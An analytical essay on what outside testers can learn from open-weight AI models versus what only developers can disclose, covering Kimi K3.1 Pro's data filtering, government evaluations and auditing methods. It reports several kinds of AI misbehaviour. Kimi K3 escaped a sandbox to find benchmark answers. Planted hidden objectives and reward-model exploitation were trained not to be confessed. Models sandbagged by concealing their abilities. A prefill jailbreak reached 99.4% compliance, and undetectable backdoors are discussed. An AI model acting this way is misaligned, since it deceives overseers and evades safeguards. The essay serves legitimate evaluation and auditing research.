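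Superagent made only 12 to 15 attempts for each model on each type of risk. Claude got a perfect score on protecting data because all 12 attacks failed, but by the same calculation as for K3, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. Claude Opus 4.8, the model that came out best, also helped run the study and write it up. Ubicloud discloses all of this except the 22% figure. Its main finding about DeepSeek is believable because Struppek and colleagues had already broken V4 Pro's safeguards with simple attacks two months earlier.

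Governments have interests of their own, which may affect what they test for. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, whose head presented its first DeepSeek study as a contest with an adversary. CAISI also checked Kimi K2 Thinking for Chinese Communist Party talking points. The result was useful, but the decision to look for them may have reflected US interests.

CAISI's conclusion that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models drew technical criticism. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, argue that three of the nine benchmarks produced most of the gap. On the first, a hacking benchmark, CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the test and estimated the rest. The second, PortBench, is private, so outsiders can't check it. CAISI scored the third, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, differently from the public leaderboard. CAISI's own figures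 support the claim that these three produced most of the gap. V4 Pro trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on them, but was never more than five points behind on the other six and beat it on four of those.

Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI gave every model the same simple tools instead of the software each was trained to use. But Brand thinks open models are close to closed ones, while Lambert thinks the gap is larger.

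CAISI has reasonable answers to much of this. It fixed its benchmarks in advance, kept some private, and gave the models similar tools and budgets to make the scores comparable. It also published findings unfavorable to American companies, including that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI's separate hacking tests don't settle the dispute. V4 Pro matched a closed model five months older on short tasks, but on the simulated company network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time.

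So there is little evidence that CAISI rigged the comparison, but the "eight months" figure depends heavily on which tests one considers important. DeepSeek's own choice of tests had made V4 Pro look better. A developer has the stronger incentive to choose favorable tests, because it is selling the model, and it can also leave out results that nobody else knows about. Outsiders have interests too, but theirs differ from one another, so if a security firm, a foreign government and the developer all report the same weakness, it is probably real.

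### Can others repeat a test and correct it?

Public weights let readers correct many of these errors. Downloaded weights stay the same, so a reader who doubts Superagent's or CAISI's results can change the setting in question and rerun the test.

Agarwal's audit shows how published weights can help correct an outside evaluation. K3 had looked badly overcautious because Moonshot's service refused or failed to answer 70% of harmless requests. On the published weights the figure was 4%, and Agarwal attributed the difference to the service's filter. In this case, though, the same person found and corrected the error.

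Nayan and colleagues come closer to correcting someone else's work. They repeated earlier researchers' experiment on how well language models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Of the 37 open-weight models they tried, 24 did better than chance. They then used prompts in which some tests looked like casual chat and some real requests looked like exam questions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.68 to 0.51, and one of Meta's Llama 3.1 fell from 0.64 to 0.49. Their earlier scores had mostly reflected the format of the prompts. This finding corrects how people measure test recognition, but it didn't overturn another team's verdict on whether a particular model was safe.

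No second team seems to have publicly rerun an outside safety evaluation on the same weights and corrected the result. Brand and Lambert criticized CAISI's evaluation without rerunning it, and they could not have rerun all of it because part of it, PortBench, is private. Ubicloud acknowledges that Superagent's attacks would come out differently each time.

Graders are another obstacle. Agarwal, Heidari and colleagues, and Nayan and colleagues all used OpenAI models to grade answers, and OpenAI can change or withdraw those models even if the weights under test stay the same. OpenAI can also cut off testers, as it did when it revoked Agarwal's access for "prohibitive biological use" after Agarwal sent the audit's biology test questions through its API. Agarwal found no sign that this had affected the results, but anyone who repeats the audit could run into the same problem.

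To make a test repeatable, testers have to publish their prompts, settings, grading instructions and logs. Developers can help by publishing the correct settings and a few reference scores, as Moonshot has done, so that a second team can tell whether it has found an error in the first team's work or made one itself.

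## What can only the developer report?

Even reliable outside tests cover only the version of a model that the developer published. They can't show directly how the developer made that version, what other versions could do, or why the developer chose to release this one. The main difficulty for the second premise, that anyone with the weights can establish what matters, is that only the developer has this information.

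### What each kind of information is for

To interpret a model's test results, people need to know what data the model was trained on and what the developer removed from it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, shows what a useful account would contain. The index scores AI companies on how much they disclose, and its criteria cover the amount of training data, the share of each language and subject, and every method used to process the data. Its sample answer on processing includes removing any overlap between the training data and test questions. If Mistral had reported whether it did this for Mistral 3, readers would have a better idea of how much the model's scores depend on memorization.

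The index also includes questions about which chips the developer used and who supplied the computing power, which can matter a great deal to governments. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin. Testing a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 is unlikely to show whether the accusation is true, because the weights don't record what hardware produced them.

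Developers can use unreleased versions of a model to check whether a safety measure worked. The cleanest method is to train two versions that differ only in that measure and give both the same test. Developers sometimes publish an earlier version as well as the final one. In *Kimi K2: Open Agentic Intelligence* (2025), Moonshot said it was releasing both the base and final weights, so outsiders can compare the model before and after its final training. But they can't study versions that the company trained and didn't release.

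Developers also see problems emerge during training. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular tested a copy of K3 on its own machines. K3 was the first open-weight model the company had seen solve any challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. It had no confirmed successes on a harder set that requires finding flaws in real targets. These results are useful to defenders, but they don't explain where the skill came from or when it appeared. A developer that tests its model throughout training may know both, and could use that knowledge to limit the skill in its next model.

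Constantin reports that K3 also escaped a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to look for a benchmark's answers online. Outsiders who catch a model doing this once can't tell whether it did the same thing hundreds of times in training. If it did, the developer may have accidentally rewarded the behavior, and the next model could have it too.

To judge whether a safeguard has failed, a tester needs to know what it was supposed to stop. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. But Moonshot argues that open models help organizations inspect and secure their own software, and a model built for that work has to look for flaws. K3's attempts could therefore be a safeguard failure or intended behavior, depending on what Moonshot meant the safeguards to stop.

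A company that hosts its own model can also see some of what people try to do with it. It may learn which attacks on the safeguards are spreading and what kinds of harmful help people want. Once others run the model on their own computers, the developer can't see what they do with it. Moonshot hosted K3.1 Pro for nearly two weeks before publishing the weights, so it could look for misuse while it could still change its plans. Counts of misuse need explanation, though, because they can include false alarms, such as when OpenAI cut off Agarwal during the K3 audit.

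Finally, only the developer can explain why it released a model and which evidence decided it. Moonshot said it limited K3.1 Pro's hacking ability to avoid pushing the frontier of such abilities with open weights. A week before the launch, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware, according to AsiaOne. Outsiders can only guess whether the proposal influenced Moonshot's decision.

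### How much did Moonshot's data removal achieve?

K3.1 Pro illustrates the difference between what outsiders can measure and what they can't. Moonshot AI made it by giving K3 much more post-training, the last stage of training, and the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this training continued. Maier reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to two sources. One was security material mixed into the general data for "mid-training," a stage between the broad initial training and post-training. The other was a set of security tasks in the model's reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds.

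Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. This is hard to reconcile with the second source, because someone must have included security tasks in the training, even if those tasks were meant to teach defense.

Before the open release, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then ran its own test, which used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To solve a task, it had at most three attempts to make the target run code that the model chose, with the software's usual defenses switched on. Constantin gives the results for four models.

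| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The released version, which anyone can now download, failed 19% of the tasks, twice the unfiltered version's 9.5%. But it still solved about four-fifths of them, and the filtering reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

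Outsiders could see that Kimi K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking than K3, but they had no way of knowing that Moonshot had also held the model back. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports results from Artificial Analysis, which tested the model before its weights were public. The score on one hacking benchmark rose from 58% for K3 to 95% for K3.1 Pro, and the score on the firm's broader Cyber Index rose from 41% to 64%.

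Since Moonshot published the weights in November, outsiders can test the released version as much as they like. But to measure what the removal did, they would need the unfiltered version, which Moonshot has not published. No outsider seems to have published a test of the removal by early December.

Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) did publish an outside study, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, but it tested whether the model refuses harmful requests, which is a different question. When they asked directly for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, the model complied 0.3% of the time. When they wrote the opening of its answer themselves, using the same short text every time, it complied with up to 99.4% of requests.

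That study measured whether the model would help, whereas the data removal was meant to reduce its skill. A model can comply with a request for an exploit and still write one that doesn't work. But because a few lines of text are enough to get past the refusals, an attacker's success depends mostly on the model's skill, which makes it more important to know whether the data removal worked.

### How far can readers rely on Moonshot's comparison?

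Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison. Maier calls it rare and suggests that other developers could report one too. But several gaps make the comparison hard to interpret.

The first is the number of tasks in the test, which neither Maier nor Constantin gives. All four scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 21, namely 7, 17, 18 and 19. If each score is the share of tasks solved, the test must have 21 tasks, a multiple of 21, or more than 220.

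If it has 21, the removal cost the model only two tasks, which could easily be luck. Suppose the two versions are really equally good, so that whenever just one of them solves a task, it is equally likely to be either. At one extreme, the released version failed the same two tasks as the unfiltered one, plus two more. The versions then differ on two tasks, and the chance that both differences favor the unfiltered version is

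(1/2)² = 25%

At the other extreme, the released version failed four tasks and the unfiltered version failed two different ones. They then differ on six tasks, and the chance that at least four of the six favor the unfiltered version is

(15 + 6 + 1) / 2⁶ ≈ 34%

So a gap like Moonshot's would appear about a quarter to a third of the time even if the removal had done nothing. With 42 tasks the chance would be between 6% and 19%, and with 210 it would be below 1%. The removal could plausibly have worked, because a model that practices hacking less should be worse at it. But readers can't tell how strong the evidence is without knowing the number of tasks.

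It is also unclear how closely the two versions matched. AsiaOne describes the unfiltered one as a "similar version" without the risk-reduction measures. If Moonshot also trained one version longer, for example, that could explain some of the gap.

It is also unclear how much data Moonshot removed. AsiaOne reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus, whereas Maier refers only to mid-training and reinforcement learning. If Moonshot left security material in the initial training data, the model could have learned a good deal about hacking before the filtered stages began, which might help explain why its score fell so little.

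K3.1 Pro's 81.0% also depends on how difficult the test is. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, each of which required it to run its own code on the target. In the ExploitBench evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, it didn't manage to do this in any of 41 tasks. Moonshot's tasks may be easier, or its hints and extra attempts may have helped. Either way, an outsider can't use the 81.0% to predict how K3.1 Pro would do on other software. If Moonshot published the test, others could at least reproduce the released version's score.

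### Was it reasonable to release the model?

According to Maier, Moonshot justified releasing K3.1 Pro on the grounds that it was behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argued that hacking ability should spread gradually and that open access helps defenders, such as people auditing old code that rarely gets a security review.

But a closed model comes with filters, and its owner can ban users who misuse it. An attacker can run K3.1 Pro without either restriction. A model can therefore be less capable than the best closed models and still be the most capable hacking tool available to someone who wants to avoid being watched. Finding out whether the release made such people more dangerous would require comparing K3.1 Pro with other open models.

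The available results on that question conflict. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash beat K3.1 Pro by almost five points on Moonshot's test, which would mean that attackers already had a better model. But Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro led a version of V4.1-Flash by 64% to 57% on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index. Moonshot's figures are therefore more favorable to its decision. The tests measure different skills, and the two evaluators may have used different versions of DeepSeek's model.

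Maier objects that outsiders can't check the comparison with closed models because Moonshot used an internal benchmark. They can't check those scores, but they can run K3.1 Pro and the closed models on a public benchmark and see whether they rank in the same order. Unlike checking the data removal, this doesn't require anything that Moonshot has kept private.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before release

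Unlike Moonshot, OpenAI tested what someone could turn its open-weight model into, as well as what the model could do when released. In fine-tuning tests on biology and hacking, gpt-oss stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold.

OpenAI also tracks a third risk, that AI will speed up its own improvement. In the summary of its model card, it reports only that the ordinary version stayed below "High" on this risk, and it mentions no attempt to train the model to be more capable in this area.

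This matters for K3.1 Pro because people can restore what a developer removes. Anyone with enough computing power could train K3.1 Pro on security exercises, much as OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss. Maier's account of Moonshot's tests mentions no such training, so the 81.0% result may understate what a well-equipped attacker could get from the model.

Outsiders could also fine-tune gpt-oss for harm, but OpenAI had expert biology data and its own training software, which it calls "field-leading," and it could run the test before releasing the weights. If an outside group tried and failed to make the model dangerous, readers would wonder whether the group lacked the skill. The same failure by the developer is more reassuring, provided the developer really tried.

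Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and recommended changes, and OpenAI disclosed how many it rejected. That information helps readers judge how far to trust the result, and no one could recover it from the weights.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models, the comparison most relevant to an attacker. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without special training. This was a demanding comparison, since the other models might have scored higher if they had been fine-tuned too. But OpenAI made the claim only for "most" of its evaluations, so gpt-oss may have been clearly ahead on some.

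### Do developers that publish weights disclose more about training?

A company can release its model's weights without being open about the rest of its work. DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 but reported no safety evaluations at the time. A fuller account of the model's safety came with peer review, when *Nature* published a paper on R1 in September, after people had been using the model for eight months.

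Peer review can still improve a developer's late account, because reviewers can ask for missing details and recommend against publication until they get them. Access to the weights doesn't give anyone this influence. But reviewers normally judge only what is submitted and don't inspect the company's training records.

OpenAI also disclosed little about its closed models. Stanford CRFM gave the company one point across 29 indicators about training data and computing power, for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. The scores are based on what OpenAI had published about o3 and o4-mini, so they don't cover gpt-oss.

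Several of the zeros were for statements that sound informative. For example, OpenAI wrote that its data processing includes "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks." The reviewers found no substantive information in this. To earn a point, OpenAI would have had to list every method it used. It also got no credit for saying it uses safety classifiers to help keep harmful material out, because it did not explain how it applied each method.

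OpenAI disclosed somewhat more about gpt-oss, but parts of its account would still fall short of the index's standard. The model card reports "trillions" of tokens of training text, while the index requires a specific number, such as 3 trillion. The card gives the hours of chip time but not how many days or weeks the training took, which the index also requires. OpenAI was more specific about biology, where it reported cutting several datasets by about half. It may have given more detail there because the data bore directly on whether the release was safe.

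Other evidence suggests that published weights and full disclosure don't reliably go together. Reuel and colleagues scored developers' own reports on social impacts. Meta and Google received almost the same score, although Meta was then known for open models and Google's leading models were closed. DeepSeek did about as well as OpenAI, and Moonshot did much worse than either. These scores cover subjects such as bias and labor, so they are only a rough guide to how much companies disclose about training. But they give no reason to assume that a developer that publishes a model's weights will also explain how it made the model.

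### Can anyone check what a developer reports?

Much of this information rests on the company's word alone. AsiaOne notes that no one has independently verified Moonshot's results, and the company had a reason to make its release look careful. A skeptic could reasonably ask why unverified claims should count for more than outside tests.

Outsiders can test some of the claims, however, and published weights let them test more. The table separates what outsiders could check from what they would still have to trust. The next section considers more indirect ways to infer how a developer trained a model.

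| What the developer reports | What outsiders can check with the weights | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The released model's test scores | The scores themselves, if the developer publishes the test and settings | Scores on private tests |
| The effect of removing training data | How much the released model knows or can do | How well the unfiltered version did |
| How the model compares with others | Its rank on tests that anyone can run | Its rank on private tests |
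| How far fine-tuning can make the model dangerous | What they can achieve with their own data and computers | What the developer achieved with its own |
| What the safeguards should stop | What the model actually refuses | What the developer intended |
| Misuse on the developer's service | Whether a reported attack also works on the downloaded model | How often people tried it and what the company did |
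| Reasons for the release | Some of the facts the developer cites | Whether those reasons decided the matter |

An outside test can sometimes disprove a developer's claim even when it couldn't have confirmed it. If Moonshot had said that the data removal left K3.1 Pro unable to hack, the 95% score that Artificial Analysis measured would have refuted it. Moonshot instead said that the model remained far better than K3, which is consistent with the outside scores.

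Checking one claim can also make a developer's other claims more or less believable. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis measured 67%, according to Franzen, so Moonshot had not exaggerated. This is modest evidence that the company reports its results honestly, but weaker evidence about the hacking comparison, where Moonshot chose the tasks and knew that no one could repeat the test. Artificial Analysis had its score before the weights were public, so hosted access was enough for this check.

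Admissions that don't help the company are easier to believe, because a company that was only trying to look good would probably leave them out. Moonshot published figures showing that removing hacking data had a limited effect and that its model had become far more capable at hacking than its predecessor. OpenAI disclosed that it had turned down recommendations that reviewers considered urgent.

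A developer can let outsiders examine the evidence for claims that can't be tested with the weights. The index gives a point to companies that name at least one financially independent organization with direct access to their training data. Stanford CRFM found no such disclosure from OpenAI. Moonshot could similarly let a government institute test the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own servers. The institute could then report whether the filtering worked, and Moonshot would not have to publish a model that is better at hacking.

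## Can outsiders recover the missing information from the weights?

Outsiders who can't see a developer's training data or unreleased models can still look for clues in the weights. They can check whether the model has memorized a text, fine-tune it to see which abilities return, or search for behavior that the developer never disclosed. These methods reveal more about what the model learned than about how the developer trained it.

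### Different training can produce the same weights

Training changes a model in small steps. At each step, the software takes a batch of *b* examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which shows how changing the weights would affect the model's error on that example. It then averages the gradients and moves the weights a small distance, set by η, in the direction that reduces the error:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b

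A training step depends only on the average of the adjustments computed from the examples in a batch. Two different batches can therefore produce almost exactly the same step, just as 2 and 6 have the same average as 3 and 5. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) used this to show that someone could replace examples in the training data and still arrive at the same model, which they call "forging."

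Thudi and colleagues studied companies that promise to remove a person's data from a trained model. Different people's data can produce the same weights, so a company can't prove from the weights alone that it left someone's data out. A training log may not prove this either. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) reports that a company that controls the training can construct a false log that omits the data and still passes existing checks.

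Forging is much harder in practice than in theory. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) finds that suitable substitute batches are extremely rare in realistic data, so a forger would need very unusual examples. Few developers are likely to search for them.

Outsiders more often face the simpler problem that several ordinary explanations fit what they see. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of an image model that drew SpongeBob even though its training data contained no pictures of him. Someone who saw only the drawings could easily have concluded that the developer trained the model on the cartoon.

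### Finding an effect without finding its cause

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned certain political subjects. Its researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant detail about who the code was for. With no such detail, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%.

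The Tibet figure comes from 250 answers, and CrowdStrike tried 121 wordings, so chance could have produced one gap of this size. Chance is less likely to explain the overall pattern, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong all led to significantly less secure code. Another AI model graded the answers, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 that a person had also graded.

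The public weights let CrowdStrike's researchers run R1 without DeepSeek's app or API, so they could rule out any filters there. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a detailed answer in its reasoning. The researchers concluded that these refusals came from the weights themselves.

But CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain why the code got worse. It thinks DeepSeek probably did not deliberately train the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values," and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it to link these groups with bad things in general, including bad code. DeepSeek could test this idea by training a version without the political examples, while outsiders can only show that the idea fits the results.

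A company choosing a coding assistant may not need to know what caused R1's flaw, since it can avoid R1 or check the code more carefully. But anyone who wants to know whether DeepSeek's next model will have the same flaw needs to know the cause.

### Can auditors find a hidden aim?

Researchers can test auditors by training a model with a secret and asking them to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Its hidden aim was to get high scores, even when that meant giving bad answers, and they trained it not to reveal this aim.

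Four teams with different access then investigated the model without knowing its hidden aim. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams identified the aim but relied heavily on samples of the training data. The team without the data failed. Four teams are too few to show exactly how much the data contributed, since they differed in other ways. Still, the result is discouraging for people who download an open-weight model, because they usually don't get its training data.

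Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 kinds of behavior, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times, without access to the model's training data. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess was enough to count as a success.

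| What the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many generated prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings for the model's own answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A tool that shifts the model's internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

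Auditors gained more from being free to prompt the model in unusual ways than from studying the weights directly. The three most successful tools don't look inside the model, and tools that read or change its internal activity did worse. Having the weights still makes the successful tools easier to use, because a hosted service may accept only ordinary chat messages.

Even 58.0% overstates what an auditor would know in practice, because the agent succeeded if any one of its ten guesses was right. A real auditor would have to work out which guess that was.

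Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. They trained some models on documents describing it and others on conversations demonstrating it. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on the models trained on documents. It helped much less with those trained on conversations, and stronger training against confession removed most of the benefit. An outsider who finds nothing wrong with a real model therefore can't tell how reassuring that is without knowing how the developer trained it.

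Newer methods make more use of the weights. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviors in hundreds of copies of one model. They trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behavior. With the adapter, an AI agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench investigations. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their own tool, only about one percentage point below the adapter.

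Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on an open copy of the model from the hidden-objective experiment. With the adapter, the model's answers disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviors, compared with two without it. But the answers never mentioned the aim behind those behaviors, which was to get high scores. An auditor with this tool could find many of a model's behaviors and still miss their cause, as CrowdStrike did.

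The adapter works best on behavior that someone added to a known starting model. In two tests, models described such behavior in 22% and 26% of their answers, compared with 8% and 10% when the behavior was already in the starting model. If a developer releases only its final model, outsiders have no earlier version to start from, so they face this harder case.

Another recent method needs the weights because it fine-tunes a limited part of the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that the method worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their planted behavior in more than half of the relevant tests and far more often than an ordinary model did. The method may not work as well on subtler behavior, which is also easier for a developer to miss.

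Training data can reveal things that are hard to find by prompting the model. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty in a model. Prompting mostly failed to uncover it, but an AI model that scanned samples of the training data flagged some of the examples that had instilled the loyalty.

### Was a particular text in the training data?

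Outsiders can sometimes learn what a model was trained on by getting it to reproduce the text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost the whole book word for word, which it could hardly do unless its training data had contained the text. But most of the models had not memorized most of the books, and a model's failure to recite a book doesn't show that the developer left it out of the training data.

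When a model can't recite a text, researchers use statistical tests called membership inference to judge whether the text was in its training data. A model usually predicts a text a little better if it saw that text in training. But some texts are easy to predict anyway, so the tester needs to know how well the model would have done without seeing the text.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, addressed this by training reference models on different random halves of a dataset. Each text was therefore in the training data of some models but not others. The researchers compared the two groups' predictions on the text and checked which group the model under test resembled more. They used 128 reference models for most tests and trained more than 4,000 in all.

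The researchers measured the test's success by its AUC, the probability that it gives a text from the training data a higher score than one from outside that data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Under typical training conditions, the best result was 0.699, on a model with 85 million weights. On the largest model, with about 1 billion weights, the AUC was 0.553, barely better than guessing.

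The test did better when a model had been trained on the same text repeatedly. For a model with 44 million weights, training twice on half the data instead of once on all of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. But developers often train on most of their data only once.

Unlike outsiders, Hayes and colleagues knew what data the model might have seen and could train similar models for comparison. Only a few large companies could afford to train even one reference model the size of Kimi K3. Large datasets also contain many near-copies, as *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out. A model may do well on an article it never saw because it saw another article that quoted most of the first.

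Testers can get a stronger signal by combining results for many texts, for example to check whether a developer trained on a whole set of test questions. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three such methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion weights. The methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%).

One method for detecting training data compares the suspect texts with similar texts that the model definitely wasn't trained on. With a good comparison set, this method was right in 28 of the 32 cases that Zarzecki and colleagues tested. Outsiders rarely have such a set, because they don't know what the developer left out. They can be sure that the model wasn't trained on newly written texts, but these may differ from the suspect texts in subject or style, and such differences can look like evidence of training. Another method needs no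 comparison set, but in the same 32 cases it classified every dataset as training data, including the half that the models weren't trained on.

These tests are therefore unlikely to settle whether Mistral 3 was trained on test questions. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that statistical detection "cannot yet replace transparent data provenance," meaning a clear account of where the data came from.

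Outsiders may be better able to answer broader questions, such as how much of a model's fine-tuning data was about medicine or law. *WARP* (2026) describes a way to estimate this by comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the base model. In controlled experiments, this method did better than methods that test one text at a time. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) instead looks for data that would be as effective for fine-tuning as the original. Such data could help someone build a similar model, but it isn't a record of what the developer used.

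Both methods need the weights from before and after fine-tuning. Researchers could try them on Kimi K2 but not on Kimi K2.5, which came without a base model.

### Checking whether a developer removed dangerous knowledge

When a developer reports that it filtered its training data, outsiders can fine-tune the model to see how easily it picks up the missing knowledge. A little fine-tuning should be enough if the model learned the subject and later training only suppressed that knowledge, but fine-tuning has to teach the subject from scratch if the model never learned it.

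*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that this difference is measurable. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data and others on data filtered to remove documents that might teach hazardous biology. The stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, including many harmless ones.

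The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered model on questions about the hazardous subjects, but about the same on general knowledge. As in the Safety Gap Toolkit, the questions about hazardous subjects tested only harmless knowledge related to them.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps. Earlier researchers had consistently needed several hundred steps or fewer to undo safeguards added after training.

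The result was even clearer when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles that had not been chosen for their biology content. The filtered models' scores on the hazardous subjects did not change, but the knowledge quickly returned in an unfiltered model with a safeguard added after training. The articles are unlikely to have taught that model so much about those subjects, so the knowledge must already have been in its weights.

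An outsider could use this test to challenge a developer's claim that its model had never learned a subject. If the knowledge returned after a little unrelated training, the claim would be hard to believe.

Confirming that filtering worked is harder. O'Brien and colleagues could attribute the missing knowledge to the filter because they compared the filtered model with an unfiltered one that had the same design and amount of training. An outsider who finds that a model knows little biology can't tell whether the developer removed the biology data, never collected much of it, or trained the model too little to learn the subject. Developers rarely publish an unfiltered model for comparison, and Moonshot did not publish one for K3.1 Pro.

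Fine-tuning can also improve a model that was not concealing any abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which auditors tried to identify models trained to conceal their abilities. Training on a single correct example restored the concealed abilities, but similar training sometimes improved the other models too. Even with this method, the auditors misjudged most of the models. Rapid improvement is therefore useful evidence of concealment, but not proof.

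The test would also take much more computing power on a leading model. Each fine-tuning run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two data-center chips, and K3 has about 400 times as many weights as their models. Their models were also weak by current standards, so the results may not apply to much more capable ones.

Outsiders also need to know what to test, but O'Brien and colleagues complain that developers describe their filtering too vaguely. In its account of gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI gives testers a subject to start with, biology, but doesn't say which parts of it the company removed.

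One could object that none of this history matters if the model is safe. *Risk-Aware Output Control* argues similarly about deleting personal data, saying that people care more about what a model produces than about what was in its training set. For a decision about one release, this is largely right. If a model lacks a dangerous ability and determined fine-tuning can't restore it, why it lacks the ability makes little difference to an attacker.

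But a developer planning its next model needs to know whether the filter worked or the model was too weak to learn the subject. If the model was too weak, a larger one trained the same way might become dangerous. Knowing the method also helps testers look for gaps. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions about hazardous subjects when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A tester told that the developer had relied on filtering would know to check for this.

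### Planted behavior that tests cannot find

So far the difficulty has mostly been a lack of data, money or good tools, but there is also a theoretical limit on detecting some deliberately planted behavior. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible test can detect some planted behaviors. For testers who have the weights and training data, they proved this only for particular learning algorithms.

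People can sometimes remove such behavior without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed how to do this when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct answer *f*(*x*) always satisfies

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

for any number *r*. Instead of asking the model about *x*, which might set off the planted behavior, a user can pick *r* at random, ask about *x* + *r* and *r*, and subtract. The model never receives the question that someone tampered with. If it is right about nearly all other questions, the result will almost always be right too.

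This defense doesn't require the weights, so it would also work on a hosted model. But it depends on a rule for working out the right reply to one message from the replies to random other messages, and no such rule is known for ordinary conversation.

The theoretical limit also doesn't cover every way of planting behavior. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels that tell it how to respond to each training example. If the attacker can teach the model a hidden rule from those examples, a defender with the weights and as many labeled examples can learn the rule too. Experiments on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights supported this.

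The defender still has to get the examples, including some that set off the hidden behavior. Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't provide them by itself, and suggests they could come from adversarial testing or from investigations after something has gone wrong.

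## What should developers still report when the weights are public?

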